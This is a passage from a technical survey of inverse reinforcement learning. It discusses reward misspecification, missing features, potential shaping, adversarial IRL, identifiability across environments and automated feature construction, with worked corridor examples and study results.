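Part of the gain comes from correcting errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked one road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. The hand-tuned penalties therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The per-road model cancelled the error by learning a large positive adjustment for that segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative adjustment for a segment that the map wrongly marked as drivable. No weight on a general attribute could make these corrections, because lowering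 the penalty on all private roads, for example, would send drivers up real private drives. But Barnes and colleagues picked these examples by looking for the largest adjustments, so the examples do not show how much of the total gain comes from such corrections.

The per-road parameters contain no information about a new road. Each parameter starts at zero, and a penalty keeps it there unless recorded trips justify changing it. A new road has no trips, so its parameter is zero even if the training data includes thousands of similar roads, and only the general attributes can distinguish it from its neighbours. Barnes and colleagues considered training in one region and deploying the result worldwide, but rejected the idea partly because the best-performing reward would then be unusable. They expected the other rewards to perform worse as well. When they tested models trained on one region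 in other regions, accuracy fell, which they attribute to local preferences. This suggests that the weights on general attributes may be local, even though the attributes themselves can be computed anywhere.

Google Maps may not need transfer, because it plans routes on the same roads where it collected the trips. The test trips also came from the same two weeks as the training trips. The system computes each road's score once and stores it, so the model's 360 million parameters do not slow down route requests. Worldwide, the combined model matched 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline. Giving up part of that improvement to handle hypothetical roads would make little sense.

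The reply works for a service with 110 million training trips and a map that changes slowly. But if the owner of the Nottingham gate started closing it, the learned adjustment would keep sending drivers there until Google retrained the model. The reply also doesn't help the maker of a household robot, who can't collect demonstrations in every customer's kitchen.

### Features missing from the list

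When a person cares about something that has no feature, an IRL program has to explain the person's behaviour with the features it has, and it may change the wrong weight. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also brings the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay close to the table.

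Keeping a probability distribution over the weights, instead of a single best guess, does not prevent this. The distribution describes which of the available rewards is most likely, and they may all be wrong. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, therefore added a second unknown. They model the probability of a demonstration x as

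P(x) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x)),

where Φ(x) is the list of feature totals, θ is a list of cost weights whose length they fix at 1, and β measures how closely the person's behaviour follows those costs. With β = 0 the person acts at random, and with a very large β the person acts almost perfectly. Most researchers choose a value for β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead infer β and θ together. If some θ explains the demonstration well, the probability gathers on that θ with a high β. If none does, the demonstration looks close to random under every θ, and the probability spreads over all of them at low values of β. The robot can treat that pattern as a warning that its list of features is incomplete.

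In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm from a shelf to a table while it held a cup of coffee. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The robot had no feature for distance from the person's body, so when participants tried to keep the cup away from themselves, confidence was rightly low under every set of weights.

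Two further tests show how the warning can fail. In one, participants again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also stayed far from the laptop. From such a path, the robot inferred with high confidence that it should avoid the laptop. This is the corridor problem again, except that the true feature, distance from the body, is missing from the robot's list. The robot would behave well in that room but might pass close to a person in a room where the laptop is elsewhere. More varied demonstrations helped somewhat, because other participants did not avoid the laptop and their paths lowered the robot's confidence.

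The opposite error occurred when participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The feature adds up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best path drops to the table immediately and slides along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy to the robot even though the robot had the right feature. Low confidence can therefore also mean that the designer's formula doesn't match what people mean by "close to the table". With all 12 demonstrations, however, the robot found the right weights.

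The same idea works when a person pushes a moving robot to correct it, but the calculation has to be faster. Bobu and colleagues compare the effort of the push with the least effort that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. If a sideways push happens to lower a cup toward the table, for example, pushing straight down would have taken less effort, so the push probably had some other purpose and the robot changes its weights only a little. In a study with 12 other participants, this method gave significantly better results than ordinary learning when the relevant feature was missing, and made no significant difference when it was present. Participants also reported less unintended learning. The robot still did not learn what they wanted, though it could in principle stop and ask. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) addresses the problem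 of adding the missing feature.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) derives a bound on how much worse a learner can perform than its teacher when the two see different features. One of its examples is a five-cell corridor with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The agent may start in any cell and has to move at every step. The teacher sees an indicator feature for each of the five cells, but the learner sees only the one for the middle cell.

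The teacher demonstrates the best policy, which goes to the right end and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. Its mirror image goes to the left end and alternates between cells 1 and 2. Both visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner who matches the totals it can see may learn either one. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy that goes to the middle and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. A learner who picks its mirror image alternates between cells 3 and 2, which is bad but better than going to the left end.

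Haug and colleagues call their measure of the danger the *teaching risk*. Let w be the true weights, scaled so that the vector has length 1, and let A be the matrix that turns the teacher's features into the learner's. The teaching risk is

ρ = the largest value of w·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 with Av = 0.

The condition Av = 0 restricts v to differences between feature totals that the learner can't observe. If the learner has only some of the teacher's features, ρ is the length of the vector of missing weights. In the corridor example, the middle cell has weight zero, so all the weight is missing and ρ has its maximum value of 1. Giving the learner the indicator for cell 5 reduces ρ to 0.77, and adding the indicator for cell 1 reduces it to 0.45.

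Suppose the learner matches the teacher's feature expectations to within ε, as far as it can see them. For a learner who only lacks features, the difference between the true values of the two policies is then less than

ε + ρD,

where D is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The first term is the guarantee of Abbeel and Ng, and more demonstrations can make it as small as we like. The second term is the cost of the missing features, and more demonstrations do not reduce it at all.

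The bound describes the worst case. On grids with 100 features, Haug and colleagues gave learners random partial views and found that performance varied less as the teaching risk fell, but learners often did well even when the risk was fairly high. The task was easier for a patient learner (one with a discount factor near 1), since it needed to find only one good cell, however distant. The measure is hard to use mainly because computing ρ requires the true weights. A teacher may know them, but the designer of an IRL system is usually trying to learn them. The confidence measure used by Bobu and colleagues is less exact, but a robot can compute it from the demonstrations alone.

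### Features that never varied in training

Neither of these methods would have detected the problem with the wet floor, because the list already included a feature for it and the demonstrations in the dry corridor fit perfectly. *GIFT* (2026) describes the general danger that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states that training did not cover.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) studies the problem for rewards that a designer writes directly. In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. The reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight into the lava.

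Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and to interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let φ̃ be the feature expectations that result from optimising the written reward there. The probability that the true weights are w is then

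P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the probability before seeing the written reward, β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Since the training environment has no lava, the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever the designer writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the initial beliefs about the weights are independent, the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava after reading the reward as it was before.

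The method is closely related to IRL. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that running maximum entropy IRL as if the designer had given β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃, and keeping the whole distribution over weights, approximates the method well. Real demonstrations from an environment without lava would also leave the weight on lava uncertain.

Even with a distribution over possible weights, a robot that maximises the average reward behaves as if the average weights were certain. If the possible lava weights average to zero, the robot drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot plan cautiously. It samples possible weights, gives each state the lowest score that any of them assigns to it, and chooses the path with the highest total of these scores.

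Suppose that, in the corridor with the wet floor, every sample gives the charger a weight of 1 but the wet-floor weights range from −5 to 5. The worst case for the trip is 8.1 − 4.5 = 3.6, so the robot goes. If the wet-floor weights range from −20 to 20, the worst case is 8.1 − 18 = −9.9, and the robot stays. This range comes from the designer's initial beliefs, and the training data do not affect it. The designer still has to guess how bad an unforeseen feature could plausibly be, though no longer its weight.

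Cautious planning also depends on each feature's zero point. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't affect ordinary planning, but it can change which option has the better worst case. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by measuring features relative to their average totals in training. They suspect this worked because the test maps were similar to the training map, so there was usually a path much like the training paths.

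The researchers ran the robots on simulated grids and counted the runs in which a robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the cells on the test maps were lava. When the robots had an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava, while the literal one often entered it. In another version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but on the test maps one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, where the readings matched. As in the example of the charger that moves, caution helps because the robot considers both explanations and looks for a place that is good under both.

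A harder test replaced the terrain indicators with 50 raw measurements for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer had built nothing to recognise lava. When the written reward was a weighted sum of the raw measurements, cautious planning again greatly reduced the number of runs that entered lava. When the reward used the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, because the classifier could only assign lava to one of those three categories and sometimes labelled it "target". A robot can be uncertain about a new terrain only if its features distinguish that terrain from familiar ones, and a short, readable list of categories can remove that distinction.

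Caution also has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. With only 5% lava, the robot can usually find a way around, but in the corridor it can't reach the charger without crossing the wet floor. They suggest that the robot should ask the designer about what it doesn't know. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) develops the method in this direction. Its agent planned cautiously when new features appeared after training, and adapted to them quickly.

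Asking works only if the robot can tell which weights are in doubt. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary widely across demonstrations, reasoning that people hold a feature steady when they attend to it. The robot names the doubtful feature and requests demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature improved the learned reward by about 2% of the possible range, while extra demonstrations without guidance made it slightly worse. Merker and colleagues list features that stay constant in training among the causes of the problem, but a test that looks for high variance is poorly suited to finding features that never change.

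*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, replaces new demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two simulated movements. The robot discards what it has learned about the doubtful weights, keeps the rest, and picks questions that reduce the remaining uncertainty. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13% after five questions. Such questions could in principle also cover the wet floor, even though the training corridor had no water, but someone would first have to think of adding water to the simulation.

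## When does a recovered reward still work under different dynamics?

A robot can also fail when its commands have new effects, even in a corridor where nothing has moved and every cell is familiar. Whether a reward that fits the demonstrations still works after such a change depends on which rewards the designer allows and how many environments the expert has demonstrated in.

### Potential shaping

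Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. Potential shaping changes the reward r for a step from state s to state s′ into

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole trajectory, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) is left. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that no other addition to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy when the dynamics are unknown.

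In the corridor of five cells, the robot starts in cell 3, the charger stands in cell 5, and γ is 0.9. Let d(s) be the number of steps from cell s to the charger, and set Φ(s) = −d(s). Shaping then adds d(s) − 0.9·d(s′), which works as a bonus for progress:

| Command in cell 3 | Next cell | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 4 | 0 | 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 |
| Stay | 3 | 0 | 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 |
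| Left | 2 | 0 | 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −0.7 |

Going to the charger and staying there is worth 8.1 under the true reward and 10.1 under the shaped one. Staying in cell 3 forever is worth 0 under the true reward and 2 under the shaped one. Shaping raises both totals by 2, which is the value of −Φ in cell 3.

Suppose an IRL program recovers the shaped reward as a table with one entry for each cell and command. A technician then wires the motor backwards, so that "right" moves the robot left. A command that pushes the robot against an end wall leaves it where it is. In the table, "right" still scores 1.1 in cell 3, 1.2 in cell 2 and 1.3 in cell 1. Repeatedly pressing "right" takes the robot to the wall in cell 1 and scores a total of 12.7, while using "left" to reach the charger scores only 6.7. The robot therefore drives to cell 1 and earns no true reward, which gives an expected value difference of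 8.1.

The bonus causes this failure only because the table stores it by command. If the program calculated d(s) − 0.9·d(s′) from the cell the robot reaches, the terms would cancel in the rewired corridor too, and the robot would go to the charger. A reward that depends only on state and action can encode where each action led under the old dynamics. In general, it can contain the term γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s), where the expectation uses the old dynamics. That term no longer cancels under new dynamics.

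### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine designed adversarial IRL, or AIRL, to separate the reward from this term. The method trains a policy to imitate the expert and, at the same time, a classifier (the discriminator) to tell the two apart. Each round begins with the policy acting in the environment while the program records its steps. The discriminator then receives steps from both sources and estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert. It has a fixed form,

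D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)),

where π(a|s) is the probability with which the program's own policy takes the action. That probability is known, so training the discriminator means fitting f. Next, the program gives the policy the reward log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The second term pays the policy for keeping its actions varied, as maximum entropy IRL requires, and f plays the part of the recovered reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy for this reward, and the next round begins.

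Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is always one half. It gives this output when exp f equals the expert's action probabilities, which makes f the expert's *advantage*, or how much an action gains or loses compared with the value of the state. If the dynamics are deterministic, the advantage is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state under the best policy. This is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V. In the corridor, for an expert who makes no mistakes, V is 8.1 in cell 3 and 9 in cell 4, so "right" scores 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 and the other two commands score below zero. Such a reward favours whatever the expert did in each state, so after a change of dynamics it is hardly more useful than a copy of the expert's policy.

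Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g represents the reward, and h accounts for the shaping. Since g depends only on the state, it cannot give a bonus for a particular command. After training, the researchers keep g and optimise a policy for it in the new environment. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, then at the ideal solution g equals the true reward and h equals V, each up to a constant.

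The proof needs a condition on the dynamics. If two state-only rewards produce the same behaviour, they can differ only by γE[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s). Neither reward depends on the action, so the difference can't depend on it either. If the dynamics are deterministic, Φ must therefore have the same value at all the states the agent can reach from s in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state leads to both in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, Φ is constant and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

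The corridor meets this condition because of the "stay" command. A chessboard floor does not if the robot has to move to a neighbouring tile at every step, because it then always alternates between white and black tiles. Suppose 9 is added to the reward of every white tile and 10 is subtracted from every black one. A robot that starts on white gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the change cancels out over each pair of steps, whatever route the robot takes. No demonstration on this floor could reveal the change. But if a fault later makes one command leave the robot standing still, the altered reward gives it 9 per step for standing on any white tile, which outweighs the 1 per step from a charger.

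Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that the condition is imprecise about actions. If the agent has a single action that may lead to any state at random, every state is linked to every other, but the agent's behaviour reveals nothing because it never makes a choice. Their exact condition is that if, in each state, a potential's expected next value is the same for every action, the potential must be constant. Checking the links between states is enough when actions have deterministic outcomes, or when each state offers at least as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states.

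Fu and colleagues ran three transfer experiments in simulation, using experts they had trained on a known reward. The smallest used random environments with 16 states and four actions. State-only AIRL recovered the true reward and produced an optimal policy under newly drawn dynamics. A version whose reward could depend on the action recovered a shaped reward, and its policy was only marginally better than acting at random.

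In the maze experiment, a point had to go left around a wall to reach a goal, and in the test environment it had to go right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. With rewards that could depend on actions, the point took its old path, which was now blocked.

The hardest test was the simulated four-legged ant with two disabled legs. Its score for running forward, averaged over five runs, was 130.3 with the reward from state-only AIRL, well below the 315.5 it reached when trained directly on the true reward. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method that judged whole trajectories scored about −44. With the AIRL reward, the ant learned to turn to face forward and crawl on its hind legs, which the expert had never done.

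The state-only restriction is a drawback if the agent also cares about its actions, for example because they use energy. Fu and colleagues measured a related loss in performance on tasks without transfer. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 1,839.8 when the reward could depend on the action and 891.9 when it could not. The expert scored 1,811.2.

### What one expert reveals and what a second adds

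AIRL limits the ambiguity by limiting the reward. To see how much ambiguity there is without such limits, Cao and colleagues suppose that the learner knows the dynamics and the expert's whole policy exactly. Their expert chooses better actions more often but not always, with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and choosing well afterwards, and λ says how random the choices are. Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so taking logarithms and rearranging gives

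r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

V is the only unknown on the right. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of V in this formula gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal. The learner is therefore left with one undetermined number per state, and the rewards from any two choices of V differ exactly by potential shaping. On the 32-by-32 grid, the reward table has 4,096 entries, while the policy has 3,072 free probabilities. The missing 1,024 numbers are the values of the cells.

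Even this much depends on the expert making mistakes, because how often the expert picks the second-best action indicates how much worse that action is. Cao and colleagues note that if the expert never errs, any reward that is positive for the expert's own action and zero for the rest would explain the behaviour.

A second expert with the same reward in a different environment supplies a second formula for that reward, with its own policy, dynamics and unknown V. The two formulas must agree for every state and action, which on the grid gives 4,096 equations in 2,048 unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant, which behaviour cannot reveal. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a computable test for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They put the equations' coefficients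 in a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. The two experts determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of unknowns, or 2,047 on the grid.

In the corridor, an expert who drove the robot with the reversed motor would be enough as a second source. Any change to the reward that remained consistent with both experts would have to be potential shaping in both corridors. "Stay" has the same effect in both, so the two potentials must be equal. "Right" leads from cell 3 to cell 4 in one corridor and to cell 2 in the other, so cells 2 and 4 must have the same potential. The same comparison in the other cells shows that all five potentials are equal, so the reward is determined up to a constant.

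The experts can also share an environment but have different discount factors. The discount factor changes how much the future counts but not the immediate reward, so this difference can be enough to separate the two. Rolland and colleagues show that it is enough in exactly those environments where a state-only reward can be recovered from a single expert.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward in environments with a variable that changes by itself, such as the weather or the stock market. An extra reward for sunshine, for example, adds the same expected amount to every policy, so nobody's behaviour could reveal it. For the same reason, missing that reward is harmless in a new environment as long as the agent can't affect the weather there either. Rolland and colleagues conclude that full identification can be too strong a requirement,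 and they give a weaker condition under which any reward that fits two experts leads to the best policy in a particular third environment.

### What a list of features rules out

A list of features can remove ambiguity without a second expert. Let U be the set of all potential-shaping terms under the expert's dynamics, and let F be the set of all weighted sums of the features. Suppose the true reward r is in F. One expert of the kind that Cao and colleagues describe narrows the candidates to r + u, with u in U. The learner accepts only candidates in F, and if r and r + u are both in F, so is their difference, u. The only remaining ambiguity therefore comes from terms in both U and F. With two experts, a term causes ambiguity only if it is in F and in the shaping sets of both environments.

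On the grid with four actions, the space of rewards has 4,096 dimensions, and U has 1,024. Four features picked at random span only four dimensions, and their span would almost certainly intersect U only at zero, so one expert would determine all four weights. AIRL's restriction works the same way with a much larger F, which contains every function of the state.

Designers do not pick features at random, however, and some natural choices fall inside U. Suppose the corridor robot's designer uses "at the charger" and a table of the progress each command made in the training corridor, d(s) − 0.9·d(s′). The second feature is a potential-shaping term, so the demonstrations determine the weight on the charger but fit equally well with any weight on progress. A progress weight of 1 gives the reward that sent the rewired robot to cell 1. A penalty on large weights would set the weight on progress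 to zero, which happens to be right in this case. It is safer to calculate progress from the cell the robot reaches than from the command it receives.

Rolland and colleagues extend their rank test to linear rewards with given features, so a designer with two experts can check the feature list before trusting the weights. They add that a smaller set of features makes identification easier. But it also makes the true reward less likely to be in F, and the argument fails if it isn't. Suppose the designer lists a single feature, the sum of "at the charger" and the progress table. No nonzero multiple of it lies in U, so one expert is enough to determine its weight, which is 1, and the fit is perfect. Yet this unique answer is the reward that loses 8.1 after the rewiring, and the designer could not detect the problem from the fit or the uniqueness of the weight.

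### Two environments that are too alike

The results so far assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly, but real demonstrations only provide estimates of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this matters with a tiny example that has two states and two actions, each labeled 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and λ is 1.

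In environment A, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does, so the expert picks each action half the time. An expert who disliked state 1 would do the same. Even a designer who has written only the one correct feature, "in state 1", cannot tell from these demonstrations whether its weight is positive or negative. The feature belongs to U because, when actions have no effect, every function of the state is a potential-shaping term.

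In environment B, the next state is 0 with a probability of only 0.25, except after action 0 in state 0, when the probability is 0.25 + β. If β were zero, actions would again have no effect, and B would leave the same ambiguity as A despite its different transition probabilities. For any β above zero, the two environments together pass the rank test, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward up to a constant.

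With β = 0.01, the expert in state 0 should slightly prefer action 1, which is a little more likely to lead to state 1. Action 1's value is higher by about 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the expert chooses it about 50.2% of the time. Under the negative of the true reward, the figure would be 49.8%. The standard error shrinks to the gap between either figure and 50% only after roughly 50,000 recorded choices in state 0. With fewer choices, the negative of the true reward fits both experts' choices almost as well as the true reward does.

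A third environment shows the cost of choosing wrongly. State 1 is now permanent, and in state 0, action 0 stays there while action 1 moves to state 1. Under the true reward, the agent should move across soon and remain there. An agent that optimises the negative reward stays in state 0 about 96% of the time at each step. Starting from state 0, it loses 9.63 compared with the best policy, counting the bonus for varied actions. Starting from state 1, it loses nothing because it can't leave. The average is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The formula they print for this environment gives a loss of only about 1.1, and their figure matches the version described here, so the formula probably contains a misprint.)

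They propose to measure how far apart the two shaping sets are, instead of asking only whether they differ. Both sets are flat subspaces that share the constant functions. Apart from that shared direction, the smallest angle between them, θ, is zero exactly when the rank test fails. If both experts come within ε of the best possible total under the recovered reward, the loss under any other dynamics is at most

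ε / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem. For small angles, halving θ makes the bound four times as large. In the two-state example, θ shrinks towards zero with β.

C can be tiny, which makes the guarantee weak in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), and for two actions and γ = 0.9 one of its factors is 2¹², or 4,096. The bound also gets worse as the experts become less random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the bound as a worst case, and their experiment supports the general pattern. Two experts moved around a grid, with wind blowing north for one and east for the other. Stronger wind increased the angle, and the recovered reward transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid with rearranged commands.

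For a single expert, they prove only that the reward transfers approximately to dynamics close to the original ones. This result covers a change such as a slightly worn motor, but probably not a reversed one.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

If the choice of environments matters this much, it may be worth letting the learner choose them. A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction of a surface, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that decides before each demonstration which of a fixed set of dynamics the expert should face.

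The program starts by using every environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the weights, it calculates how much a change in the weights would alter the expert's behaviour in each environment. Changes that amount to potential shaping don't affect behaviour, so an environment gives no information about them. The program then chooses the environment where a demonstration would reveal most about the combinations of weights that are still uncertain, gets a demonstration there, and updates its estimate.

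After n rounds, the worst loss across the available environments is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the opening phase. If the learner kept cycling through the environments, the bound would grow with their number, because the learner would keep collecting demonstrations where little was left to learn. For dynamics outside the set, a further loss may remain if they depend on combinations of weights that no available environment reveals, and more demonstrations in the available environments don't reduce this loss.

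In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. The version with the opening phase, the one the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The program often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good.

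Villin and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 1,000 unseen dynamics, using randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method first received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten dynamics. In one kind of training set, the dynamics were all about equally different from each other, and in the other, the differences were uneven. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100.

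| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after the opening phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when the differences were uneven. When they were even, taking turns was nearly as good, and most of the benefit came from using several environments. The last two rows show that a reward does not always transfer better than a policy. With demonstrations from only one environment, the learned reward did worse on unseen dynamics than simply copying the expert's actions.

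These results assume that the features are known and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, so the guarantee depends on the designer's list of features as much as Abbeel and Ng's 2004 guarantee does. In the experiments, the features were indicators for individual states and actions, so the learned weights would not carry over to a new layout. The learner also has to know how random the expert's choices are, although a wrong value adds only a limited error. Villin and colleagues leave learned features to future work and suggest taking them from the last hidden layer of a neural network.

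### Solving both environments together

Even if the learner has resolved the ambiguity about which reward to choose, its estimate of that reward still contains errors. The usual procedure estimates the reward from the demonstrations, then plans in the new environment as if the estimate were correct, so the errors carry over. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares this two-stage procedure with a coupled one that solves the equations of both environments at the same time.

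The advantage is easiest to see in the algebra. The reward comes from an intermediate quantity q, which solves a linear equation Kq = u in the old environment. K describes that environment's dynamics, and u comes from the expert's choices. A fixed linear step M turns q into the reward. If the program's solution is slightly wrong, say q + δ, the two-stage procedure plans with M(q + δ), and the new environment inherits the error Mδ. Near the correct answer, solving both sets of equations together has the effect of adding a correction,

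M K⁻¹(u − K(q + δ)) = −Mδ,

which cancels the inherited error. The cancellation isn't complete in practice, because the program has to estimate K from a limited number of recorded steps, and that error remains. The method has the name "minimax" because it looks for a solution that minimises the violation of the equations while a second function searches for the situations in which the violation is greatest.

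One test used a simulator of sepsis patients with 128 states and eight treatment combinations. The training data were 2,500 episodes of expert treatment from the original environment and 25,000 episodes, without rewards, from an environment with altered dynamics. In the setting where the new policy was least random, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error in estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the loss from treatment decisions fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. Estimates of patient outcomes can be inaccurate and still rank the treatments correctly, so in this simulator, at least, the coupled method is more useful for predicting outcomes than for choosing treatments.

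The analysis resolves the ambiguity between rewards only by assuming that the designer knows the average reward in every state under some reference policy, which is "no treatment" in the sepsis experiment. Knowing these averages fixes the potential, because a shaped reward would give "no treatment" the wrong score in at least one state. If the designer's scores for "no treatment" are wrong, the recovered reward contains a potential-shaping term from the old environment, and solving the two environments together does not remove it.

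## Can a program build reward features out of simpler ones?

All the identifiability results take the designer's list of features as given. A designer who can't write down the right features may still be able to list simpler hand-made measurements, called *component features*, from which a program can build them. For example, a program can combine "near the laptop" and "the cup is full" into "near the laptop with a full cup", which the designer in the earlier example might not have thought of. The designer can include dozens of component features that may turn out to be irrelevant, as long as the program can tell which ones to use.

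### Adding a feature where the plan goes wrong

Maximum margin planning, one of the methods in the Pittsburgh taxi comparison, looks for weights that make the demonstrated path cheaper than every other path by a margin. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended it to construct new features. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, repeats four steps:

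1. Fit the weights of the current features.
2. Plan the cheapest path under the resulting costs, with a discount for every cell that is not on the demonstrated path.
3. Train a classifier on the component features to tell the cells of the planned path from those of the demonstrated path.
4. Apply the classifier to every cell of every map, and add its output as a new feature.

The new feature raises the cost of ground that resembles the planner's mistake and lowers the cost of ground that resembles the demonstration.

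In one test of MMPBoost, a teacher drew routes on an overhead image of outdoor terrain. The components were little more than the image's brightness at each point and five blurred copies of the image. Weighted sums of these can't pick out a road, so linear maximum margin planning gave nearly every cell the same cost and planned straight lines. The first feature that MMPBoost constructed was largely a road detector, and on an image of a different area, MMPBoost's routes were much closer to the teacher's. In another test, Ratliff and colleagues used 301 examples of a person driving an off-road robot. After a few rounds of boosting, the planned paths matched the driver's better than paths from a cost system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field trials.

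A reader can recognise the road detector from a picture of its output, but its formula is a tree with up to ten leaves, and the final cost function is the sum of one such tree from each round.

### Reading features off a tree

FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning), which Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) designed, also uses trees but builds features with shorter formulas. As Arora and Doshi describe it, the algorithm starts with no features and repeats these steps:

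1. Find a score for every state such that the demonstrated actions are optimal. Many sets of scores qualify, so the program prefers one that the current features can nearly express.
2. Fit a regression tree to the scores. Each branch tests one component feature, and each leaf predicts the average score of the states that reach it. The program keeps the tree as small as it can without losing much accuracy.
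3. Turn each leaf into a new feature, which equals 1 in the states that reach the leaf and 0 elsewhere.

The formula for each new feature is the answers that lead to its leaf, joined by "and". Suppose the first step gives a score of −1 to being near the laptop with a full cup and 0 to the other three combinations. A tree with no branches predicts −0.25 for all four, and its squared errors add up to 0.75. Testing "near the laptop" reduces the sum to 0.5, then testing "the cup is full" in the states near the laptop reduces it to zero. One of the three leaves is the missing feature, "near the laptop and the cup is full". A component such as "near the window" would not reduce the error, so the tree would leave it out.

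The first scores are rarely this tidy, since they are only one of many sets that fit the demonstrations. Repetition helps because the scores in the next round are chosen to be nearly constant within each group of states the tree has formed, so a small tree can describe them more easily. Arora and Doshi note that the regression makes each round slow, but FIRL needs fewer rounds than the algorithm of Abbeel and Ng. Later methods fit the whole tree by gradient descent.

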